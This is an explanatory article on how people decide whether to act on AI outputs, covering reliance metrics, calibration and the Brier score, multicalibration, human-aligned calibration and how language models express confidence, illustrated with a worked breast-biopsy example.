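# Confidence Reporting and Interpretable Monitoring for People Who Decide on the Basis of AI Outputs

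## What does a person need to know before acting on an AI system's output?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system makes a recommendation, and a person makes the final decision and is usually responsible for it. Doctors work this way with software that reads scans, and weather forecasters with computer models. Because AI systems make mistakes, the person has to judge case by case whether to act on a recommendation, but the recommendation alone gives them little basis for that judgment.

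A doctor looking at a scan of a lump in a patient's breast must decide whether to order a biopsy, in which a needle removes tissue for testing. A needless biopsy exposes the patient to pain, worry and some risk, but an untreated cancer may spread. An AI system analyses the same scan and reports "malignant, 60%". The doctor has also examined the patient and knows the family history, and she must decide how much weight to give the report relative to her own opinion.

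A doctor may know that the system was right on 90% of the scans in its maker's tests. That figure describes many past cases, and how well it applies to her current patient depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes random errors, which follow no pattern a person could recognise, from systematic errors, which do. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the system if it is right more often than the person, and otherwise never to follow it. If some errors are systematic, a person who recognises the cases where the system is likely to be wrong can do better than either policy.

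Suppose, for example, that four scans in five show ordinary tissue and the rest show dense tissue. The system is right 95% of the time on ordinary tissue and 70% on dense tissue, so its average accuracy is 90%. A doctor who is right 80% of the time on both kinds would reach 90% if she always followed the system, but 92% if she followed it on ordinary tissue and used her own reading on dense tissue. She can see how dense the tissue is, but she can't tell from the system's average accuracy how badly it does on dense tissue.

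Several kinds of information could help her. The 60% is one, since it states the system's confidence in this output, but it is accurate only if about 60% of the lumps that get this figure prove malignant. The system could also give reasons, for instance by marking the part of the scan that most influenced its result, so that she could check whether that part looks suspicious to her. The hospital could supply the system's record on similar cases. A monitor, a separate tool that tracks the system's reasoning or internal activity, could warn her that something about this output looks wrong. But any of these might only make her more comfortable with the system, whether or not it is right about this lump.

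### Reliance, trust and the ways they go wrong

The difficulty is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described process plants in which a computer ran normal operations while a human operator stood by. She observed that engineers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including watching the automation. But experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. The skills needed to take over also fade when the computer does the work.

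A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was inadequate to begin with, the operator has no standard for accepting or rejecting what the computer does. A doctor is in much the same position if her hospital bought an AI system because it reads scans better than she does. She can check the system only to the extent that she knows things it does not, or learns where it tends to fail. Bainbridge suggested that where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

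In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two errors people make when using automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that failures go unnoticed, and disuse is neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms. False alarms often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, which is automating a job without due regard for how well people will perform the work left to them.

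Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, traced misuse and disuse in part to a mismatch between people's trust and what the automation can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits. Lee and See advised engineers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". Beyond the right average level of trust, they wanted trust to rise and fall with capability and to be specific to a particular function at a particular time. In the invented example, a doctor who met this standard would trust the system's readings of ordinary tissue a good deal and its readings of dense tissue much less.

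Trust in this sense is the attitude of expecting that the system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Lee and See describe how beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour, but trust doesn't always lead to reliance, as when an operator trusts a controller but has no time to engage it. Schemmer and colleagues describe the reverse, a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available.

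Experiments also find that people's reported reliance on AI only loosely matches their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how far they followed its recommendations, accounting for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

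Overreliance is following an AI system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors in each case. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that lead people into these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without weighing the evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm's advice, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015 among people who had seen an algorithm err. A doctor can overrely without automation bias if she weighs the evidence carefully and still accepts a wrong recommendation.

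### How researchers measure reliance

Agreement with an AI system is weak evidence of reliance. If a doctor already thinks a lump is malignant and the AI agrees, her answer stays the same, so an observer cannot tell whether she relied on the AI. Researchers therefore borrow a design from older studies of human advice. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found this sequence in 20 of them.

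With a yes-or-no question there are eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. In four of them the person and the AI agree from the start, and Schemmer and colleagues leave these out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the same rule, on the ground that such cases may reflect nothing more than the person's own judgement. Four outcomes remain:

| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer |
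|---|---|---|
| **AI right, person's first answer wrong** | Correct AI reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI wrong, person's first answer right** | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn each row into a rate:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ all cases in the top row
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ all cases in the bottom row

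In a hypothetical set of 100 scans, the doctor at first disagrees with the system on 30. The system is right in 20 of these cases and she is right in 10. She switches to the system's answer in 12 of the 20 and in 3 of the 10, so her RAIR is 12/20, or 60%, and her RSR is 7/10, or 70%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also uses a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of all initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Hers is 15/30, or 50%. A doctor who tossed a coin at every disagreement would have the same switch fraction on average, but her RAIR and RSR would both be about 50%. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, so only a sum above 100% indicates that a person is telling right advice from wrong.

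Schemmer and colleagues used their measure in an experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. About half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the classifier. Without highlighting, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched in about 30% of cases when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong, which looks more like a general habit of keeping one's first answer. With highlighting, RAIR rose to 38.87% and RSR was 69.45%, so the gap between switching to right and to wrong advice grew from under two percentage points to about eight. Each rate has a standard error of about three points, so this growth may be due to chance.

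A single combined score can hide such patterns. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The improvement came from cases in which the AI was right. People did not get better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them.

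*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses knowing how often the AI is right in general with judging whether to follow it in the case at hand. The definition also relies on hindsight. Suppose the doctor first thought the lump benign, ordered the biopsy because of the 60%, and the sample came back benign. The table would count this as overreliance, although ordering the biopsy may have been sensible given what she knew.

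Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as a probability:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

The appropriate level of reliance on an AI system is that of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information and stakes. Relying on it more than that is overreliance, and relying on it less is underreliance. A person can also rely on it the right amount but in the wrong cases, so Guo and colleagues separate the loss from each kind of error.

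In the example of the doctor's 30 disagreements with the system, she gets one point for each correct final answer. We assume, generously, that the scans contain enough information to settle every disagreement. A perfect decision-maker would switch 20 times and score 30. The doctor switches only 15 times, and the best possible score with 15 switches is 25. The 5 points lost by switching too seldom are her reliance loss. Her actual score is 19, from 12 correct switches and 7 correct refusals. The further 6 points lost by switching in the wrong cases are her discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of what a perfect combination would gain over the better of the person and the AI alone. Always following the system would score 20, one point more than the doctor scored. A perfect combination would gain 10 points over that, so the losses are 0.5 and 0.6.

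Distinguishing reliance loss from discrimination loss matters because they have different remedies. Telling the doctor how accurate the system is might reduce her reliance loss, but it would do little for her discrimination loss. To reduce that, she would need better information about individual cases or closer attention to the information she has.

All these measures come from a narrow set of situations. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices and that 7 simulated the AI system. Most of the tasks had a fixed right answer, which much generative AI output lacks. The answer-first design also makes people form a view before they see any advice. In a clinic, "malignant, 60%" may be on the screen before the doctor has looked at the scan properly, so automation bias could well be stronger there than the experiments suggest.

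### One output, or a system over time

The report of 60% concerns one patient on one day. Monitoring a system's performance from month to month is a separate task, and usually the responsibility of the hospital, which can retrain staff, restrict the system's use or withdraw it. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the system begins to overstate the risk of cancer. The doctor still sees "malignant, 60%" and cannot detect the change from that report. The hospital could detect it by comparing several hundred reports with biopsy results, but the doctor could not use that comparison to determine whether the system is wrong about this particular lump.

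Lee and See come close to this distinction with what they call temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability rather than only long-term ones. In the experiments they review, trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually after a repair. A model that included this delay accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. A small fault with unpredictable results also damaged trust more than a large but constant error. People who stop using a system they distrust may never see that it has improved.

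Users' impressions are therefore a poor way to track a system's performance, and a hospital needs a record of outputs and outcomes. In the biopsy case, even that record is incomplete, because only patients who have the biopsy get a prompt answer. A cancer that both the doctor and the system mistook for a harmless lump enters the record months or years later, if at all.

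## When is a confidence figure accurate, and when is it useful?

A hospital that records its AI system's outputs and their outcomes can check the system's confidence figures. The system is calibrated if about 10% of the outputs given 10% confidence prove correct, about 60% of those given 60%, and so on for every other figure. But a calibrated figure can be useless to a doctor, and even an informative one can lead her to the wrong decision when she combines it with what she knows herself.

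### Measuring calibration

Let Y = 1 for a patient with cancer and Y = 0 for a patient without, and let f be the probability of cancer that the system reports. The system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that it reports,

Pr(Y = 1 | f = p) = p

When there are only two possible outcomes, this condition also covers the system's confidence in its label, because "malignant, 60%" means a 60% chance of cancer and "benign, 97%" means a 3% chance. For systems that choose among many labels, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the same condition to the label the system picks, so of 100 outputs marked 80%, 80 should be right.

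No finite record can confirm the condition exactly, because a system may report 61.3% once and never again. Researchers therefore sort outputs into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that proved right. A chart of these pairs is called a reliability diagram, and on it a calibrated system's points lie along the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the chart to one number:

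ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m and n is the total. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 outputs have an average confidence of 90% but only 80% of them are right, while the other 600 have an average confidence of 60% and 60% are right. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.04, or four percentage points. The result depends on the choice of bins, and overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin can cancel out.

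Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time tended to be overconfident, typically with an ECE of 4 to 10 points. They recommended a simple correction, temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score for each label before it converts the scores into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by a single number T. With two labels, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). Engineers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled cases held back from training. For one network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3.

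Dividing the scores by T never changes which label has the highest score, so the system is right just as often. With two labels, a patient whose figure was higher than another's before the correction also still has the higher figure afterwards. Temperature scaling can therefore make a doctor's figures more accurate without making the system any better at telling cancers from harmless lumps. However, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) warn in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the held-back set is so small that it contains no errors, the method will make an overconfident system more overconfident.

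### Discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose 1,000 patients have suspicious lumps, and 200 of them have cancer. System A reports a 20% chance of cancer for every patient. System B reports 60% for 300 patients, of whom 180 have cancer, and about 3% for the other 700, of whom 20 have cancer. Both systems are calibrated. But System A in effect calls every lump benign with 80% confidence, and is wrong about 200 patients without indicating which ones. System B's figures separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, a property called discrimination.

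The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. System A scores (200 × 0.8² + 800 × 0.2²) / 1,000 = 0.16, and System B scores about 0.09. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out how the score splits into three parts:

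Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

- Miscalibration = (1/n) Σ nₖ (fₖ − ȳₖ)²
- Discrimination = (1/n) Σ nₖ (ȳₖ − ȳ)²
- Uncertainty = ȳ (1 − ȳ)

Here fₖ is a figure the system reports, nₖ is the number of patients who get it, ȳₖ is the share of those patients who have cancer, and ȳ is the share in the whole group. Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for both systems, since it depends only on the patients, and miscalibration is zero for both. Discrimination is zero for System A. For System B it is 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.7 × (0.029 − 0.2)², or about 0.069, which lowers its score to 0.091. Anyone who knows that a fifth of such patients have cancer can score 0.16 by reporting 20% every time, so *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats the uncertainty term as the benchmark a useful forecast must beat.

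The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of cancer is p but reports q. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what she reports, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. If she believes 60% and reports 60%, she expects a score of 0.24. If she exaggerates to 100%, she expects a worse score of 0.40. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. Without the squaring, the score would be the absolute difference between report and outcome. She would then expect 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reports that Brier remarked that forecasters could not game his score.

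Low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a confidence figure is useful, since a system can bring the error to zero by reporting the average for everyone. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a correction method previously recommended for its low calibration error. Across seven image classifiers with 100 categories, the method cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score from 0.039 to 0.003 (on a scale multiplied by 100), but discrimination fell from 0.702 to 0.128 and accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. Another method, which fits a smooth rising curve to the outcomes, lowered miscalibration only to 0.033 but left discrimination intact and accuracy at 77.3%. A developer who looked only at calibration error would have chosen the first method despite the large loss of accuracy.

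### From a probability to a decision

How high a probability must be before a doctor acts depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let a needless biopsy cost 1 and a missed cancer cost 9, and count nothing for correct decisions. If the probability of cancer is p, a biopsy has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and no biopsy has an expected cost of p × 9. The biopsy is the better choice when 1 − p < 9p, which means when p is above 10%. In general,

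action threshold = cost of a needless action ÷ (cost of a needless action + cost of a missed case)

The threshold can be far from 50%. A report of "benign, 80%" means a 20% chance of cancer, and at these stakes the doctor should order the biopsy. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100. The threshold is 50/150, so one should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above a third.

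With System A, every patient is above the 10% threshold, so the doctor orders 1,000 biopsies, 800 of them needless, for a loss of 800. With System B, she orders biopsies only for the 300 patients at 60%. Of those biopsies, 120 are needless, and she misses 20 cancers among the other 700 patients. Each missed cancer counts as much as nine needless biopsies, so the loss is 120 + 20 × 9 = 300.

Without any system, a doctor who knew only that a fifth of such patients have cancer would also order a biopsy for everyone, at a cost of 800. System A saves her nothing, and System B saves her 500 per 1,000 patients. This saving is the value of information, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define as

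value of information = best expected result with the signal − best expected result without it

A perfect test would be worth 800 here, so System B provides five-eighths of all the value there is to gain.

"Best" in the definition refers to an ideal decision-maker who knows how the signal relates to outcomes. A hypothetical System C might sort the patients exactly as System B does but report 5% where System B reports 60%, and 1% where System B reports 3%. A doctor who took those figures at face value would order no biopsies and miss all 200 cancers, for a total loss of 1,800, which is worse than having no system. A doctor who had learned from the hospital's records that a reported 5% corresponds to a 60% chance of cancer would do as well as with System B.

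| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Cost if the doctor takes the figure at face value | 800 | 300 | 1,800 |
| Lowest cost possible with the figure | 800 | 300 | 300 |
| Value of information | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Poor calibration is therefore the easier fault to fix. A hospital with enough records can turn System C into System B by relabelling its figures. Relabelling can't make System A distinguish between patients, because it gives them all the same figure.

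The value also depends on how harmful each error is. If a missed cancer were 99 times as harmful as a needless biopsy, instead of 9 times, the threshold would be 1%. The doctor would then order biopsies even for the patients at 3%, and System B would be worth nothing to her, although its Brier score would be the same. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that two sets of judgments with equal discrimination can support opposite decisions at different thresholds. Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that every way of weighting the outcomes has an equivalent proper scoring rule, so a hospital that knows its weights can use them to score a system directly. In a demonstration with hospital records and chest X-rays, they gave one point for a biopsy that found disease, none for a needless one and half a point for not doing one. An ideal user of all the information would have scored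 about 0.12 points more than someone who ignored it, or roughly 25% more.

The calculation for System B assumes that the doctor otherwise knows only the average. If she can already pick out the same 300 patients by examining them, System B adds nothing. Guo, Hartline and colleagues therefore measure how much information a signal adds to what a person's decisions already reflect. They applied this measure to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. Of the video features, whether a face flickered held the most information that people had left unused and the least that the AI had. Showing people the AI's predictions closed only part of that gap.

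### Subgroups and changed conditions

A figure can be right on average and wrong for recognisable groups of patients. Suppose that, of the 700 patients given a 3% risk of cancer, 600 have ordinary breast tissue and 100 have dense tissue. Of the 20 cancers among them, 5 are in patients with ordinary tissue and 15 are in patients with dense tissue. The figure is correct for the 700 together, but 15% of the patients with dense tissue have cancer. That is above the threshold, and a doctor who relies on the figure will send them home.

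Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, requires the figures to be calibrated within every group S in a chosen collection:

|Pr(Y = 1 | f = p, patient in S) − p| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The groups may overlap, and there may be very many of them. Calibration for a few broad groups is not enough, because a bank could give every member of a disadvantaged group that group's average chance of repaying a loan. Its figures would be calibrated for the group, but members who were likely to repay would lose out. At the other extreme, calibration for every conceivable group would require perfect prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues settle for groups that are reasonably large and that a simple computation can pick out from the data. Their algorithm looks for a group and a range of figures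 where predictions and outcomes differ, shifts the predictions there, and repeats until no gap exceeds the tolerance. The corrected predictions are no less accurate overall than the originals.

Ordinary recalibration can leave such gaps. In an example from *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), it reduced a measure of overall miscalibration from 0.057 to 0.004, which is no more than chance would produce in a perfectly calibrated model. A related measure of miscalibration in the worst subgroup fell only to 0.017. Some of that difference is expected, since the worst of many subgroups will look bad partly by chance.

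Testing is needed to tell whether correcting for subgroups separately is worthwhile. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta runs on hundreds of its models. Engineers list the features that matter, such as age and country, and the method finds the miscalibrated groups. In live comparisons it significantly outperformed a standard correction on 24 of 27 models, and across more than 120 models it reduced ECE in 86% of cases. But the corrections need data that could otherwise be used to train the model. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) cites benchmark tests in which ordinary calibration methods produced better multicalibration than setting data aside to correct for subgroups. A hospital has far less data than Meta, and may have only a few dozen patients with dense tissue and a given confidence figure.

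Calibration also depends on conditions staying the same. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues assume that the cases used to fit the correction and the cases the system later handles come from the same population. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse when the data changed.

A change in how common the disease is can by itself make a confidence figure inaccurate. System B reports 60% for 90% of the cancers and for 15% of the harmless lumps. In a screening clinic where only 50 in 1,000 patients have cancer, it will report 60% for 45 patients with cancer and about 143 without, so only about 24% of the patients given that figure have cancer. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the chance of cancer is above 10% would still be right to order one for these patients. If her threshold were between 24% and 60%,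 the outdated figure would lead her to order biopsies when she should not.

### When the person has evidence of her own

A doctor rarely acts on the system's confidence figure alone, because she has also examined the patient. A figure that is calibrated across all patients may not be calibrated among those whose examination made her suspicious, or among the rest. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that this can keep a sensible person from making the best decisions even when the system is perfectly calibrated overall.

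Suppose a different system sees only the scan, on which harmless scars from old operations look like tumours. The doctor knows which patients have had operations. Before she sees the system's figure she rates her own suspicion as low or high, and 1,000 patients divide as follows:

| Doctor's own suspicion | System reports 15% | System reports 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72 of 600 have cancer (12%) | 5 of 100 have cancer (5%) |
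| High | 48 of 200 have cancer (24%) | 75 of 100 have cancer (75%) |

The system is calibrated, because cancer is present in 120 of the 800 patients it puts at 15% and 80 of the 200 it puts at 40%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since 11% of the patients she rates low have cancer, compared with 41% of those she rates high. But among the patients she rates low, those the system puts at 40% are less likely to have cancer than those it puts at 15%, because most of the lumps given the higher figure in this group are scars. If her threshold for ordering a biopsy is a 10% chance of cancer, she should order one for a low-suspicion patient when the system reports 15% but not when it reports 40%.

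Hardly anyone would use a confidence figure that way. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person's decisions are monotone, meaning that if she would act given her own confidence and the system's, she would also act if either were higher. The best monotone policy in this example is to order a biopsy for everyone, for a total loss of 800, the same as with no information. Without this restriction, the best policy skips the 100 low-suspicion patients at 40%, for a loss of 750. The system's figure has some value when combined with the doctor's judgment, but she can benefit from it only by trusting the system less when it is more confident.

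Their theorem states that in infinitely many decision problems like this one, the system is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true probability, yet every monotone policy does worse than the best policy. A better model would not necessarily help. The result can hold even if the system reports the exact probability given all the information available to it, because the problem comes from information that only the person has.

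In the theorem, "rational" describes only people who must work out a policy from experience and who reasonably expect a higher figure to mean a higher chance. An ideal decision-maker who had memorised the table would follow the reversed policy, and the value of information assumes such a person.

### Human-aligned calibration

The remedy is to rule out such reversals. A system's confidence is perfectly aligned with a person's if, whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′,

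Pr(Y = 1 | system's confidence b, person's confidence h) ≤ Pr(Y = 1 | b′, h′)

A looser version, α-alignment, allows reversals of up to α and ignores a small fraction of cases. A system that is both aligned and calibrated has human-aligned calibration. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that under perfect alignment some monotone policy is optimal. Under α-alignment, some monotone policy falls short of the best policy by at most a fixed multiple of α. The multiple depends on the losses assigned to the errors and is 10.5 in the biopsy example. The largest reversal in the example is seven percentage points, from 12% to 5%, so the theorem guarantees a loss of no more than 0.735 per patient. The guarantee is very loose here, since the actual loss is 0.05.

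Alignment does not make a figure informative. System A's 20% for everyone is aligned with any doctor whose own suspicion rises with the true probability, but it is still useless.

Multicalibration can achieve alignment if the groups are defined by the person's own confidence. In the example, the doctor enters "low" or "high" before she sees a figure. The system then reports 12% or 5% for the patients she rates low and 24% or 75% for those she rates high. Each figure is accurate for the patients who get it, so a higher figure always means a higher chance of cancer. The doctor can apply her 10% threshold directly and reach the lowest possible cost of 750. If the figures are off by up to α/2 at each level of the doctor's confidence, two errors can add up to a reversal of at most α, so multicalibration to within α/2 is enough for α-alignment.

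For this to work, the doctor must commit to an opinion before seeing the system's figure, and the hospital needs enough past cases at each level of her confidence to correct the figures. Since the corrected figure already takes her opinion into account, she should not add it again. If she sees 12% and thinks "but I wasn't suspicious, so it must be less", she counts the same evidence twice.

There is still little evidence that alignment improves real decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed about 15,000 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, such as recognising cities in photographs and spotting sarcasm. As the theory assumes, people on all four tasks raised their confidence more when the AI's figure was higher, whatever their own starting view. People with AI help outperformed the AI's figures alone only on the cities task, where alignment was best. But the tasks also differed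 in many other ways, and both researchers advise caution.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a follow-up controlled experiment on 703 people. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, saw the AI's confidence, and could then revise the guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, and the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Participants whose first guess was poor switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups. But biasing the cards also changed the quality of the participants' own evidence.

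A fourth group better isolates the effect of the AI's figures. It saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group, and the only difference was that a multicalibration step had adjusted the figures. The largest reversal shrank from 20 points to 12, and participants' final guess was the best one about two percentage points more often. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a finer correction to have a larger effect, but the experiment did not test one.

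Alignment may also make a system easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment, the best policy is to apply a cut-off to the system's figure for each level of the person's own confidence. A doctor who has four levels of suspicion and uses a system with 100 possible figures would then have to learn only four cut-offs, instead of up to 400 separate rules, one for each combination. The result assumes that she learns the outcome of every case whatever she decides. This is realistic for a doctor who starts an antibiotic while waiting for a laboratory culture, but not for one who decides on biopsies, because she may never learn the outcome when she decides against one.

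Confidence figures can also be used to teach people to judge probabilities, and for this purpose less accurate figures may work better. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with a classifier that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy; another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were more extreme; and a third saw only its labels. Calibration improved only in the group that saw the cautious figures, where the miscalibration part of the Brier score fell from about 0.06 to 0.04. Novices tend to give probabilities that are too extreme, and seeing the cautious figures apparently helped them hold back. This group improved no more than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy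 ones.

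## Can language models say how sure they are?

A system that labels scans "malignant" or "benign" computes a probability for each label. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answer in words, and the probabilities it computes are for which piece of text comes next. A doctor who asks whether a drug is safe for a patient with kidney disease wants to know how likely the answer is to be true, and getting that probability takes an extra step.

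### Where a confidence figure can come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" can serve as confidence figures. Suppose they are 0.54, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.02, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens that are not answers. Dividing by the total for the four letters gives 0.54/0.80, or 67.5%, for A. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

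Token probabilities work less well when the model answers in its own words. The probability of "Paris" falls if the model might equally have written "The capital is Paris", even though the answer is the same. Token probabilities also mislead when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of the token "C" mostly reflects that sentence. Some companies also withhold the probabilities. Michael and colleagues could analyse them for only three of their 11 models.

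Another method is to ask the same question several times. The model picks each token partly at random, so the answers can differ, and the share that agree is a measure of confidence. This method needs only the model's text, so it works on a closed model, one that outsiders can use but not inspect. But ten answers cost ten times as much as one, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers agree. The method also fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The most common answer was wrong for 893 of them.

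The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number alongside its answer, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Any model can do this, but it generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number depends on how the user words the request and on which numbers people tend to write. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

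A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. While the model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record these for many questions with known answers and fit a formula that predicts from them whether the model will be right. Applying the formula to a new question takes almost no computation. Fitting it requires access to the activations, so only the company that runs a closed model can build a probe for it.

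Cacioli compared several of these signals on the same 1,000 trivia questions using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the figure | AUROC for Gemma 3 4B | Extra cost | Open to users of a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.554 | Almost none | Yes |
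| Token probabilities | 0.701 | None | Sometimes |
| Probe | 0.619 to 0.837, depending on where it reads | Labelled questions | No |
| Agreement among ten samples | No comparable figure | Nine more answers | Yes |

Cacioli reports 0.999 for repeated sampling, but that figure comes from ranking questions by how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires the answer key. It shows that this model is nearly always consistently right or consistently wrong on a given question. A user without the key can see only whether the answers agree, and would do worse. This small model's stated confidence, which any user can ask for, was the least informative signal.

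### Tests of stated confidence

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the stated numbers of 15 larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand and kept them private, so that no model could have met them in training. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds: spatial puzzles, calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a wrong answer, requests for a particular word in a well-known book, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. Each model went through the set three times, giving an answer and a probability from 0 to 100.

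Someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation as the Pro, had the worst, 0.367. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

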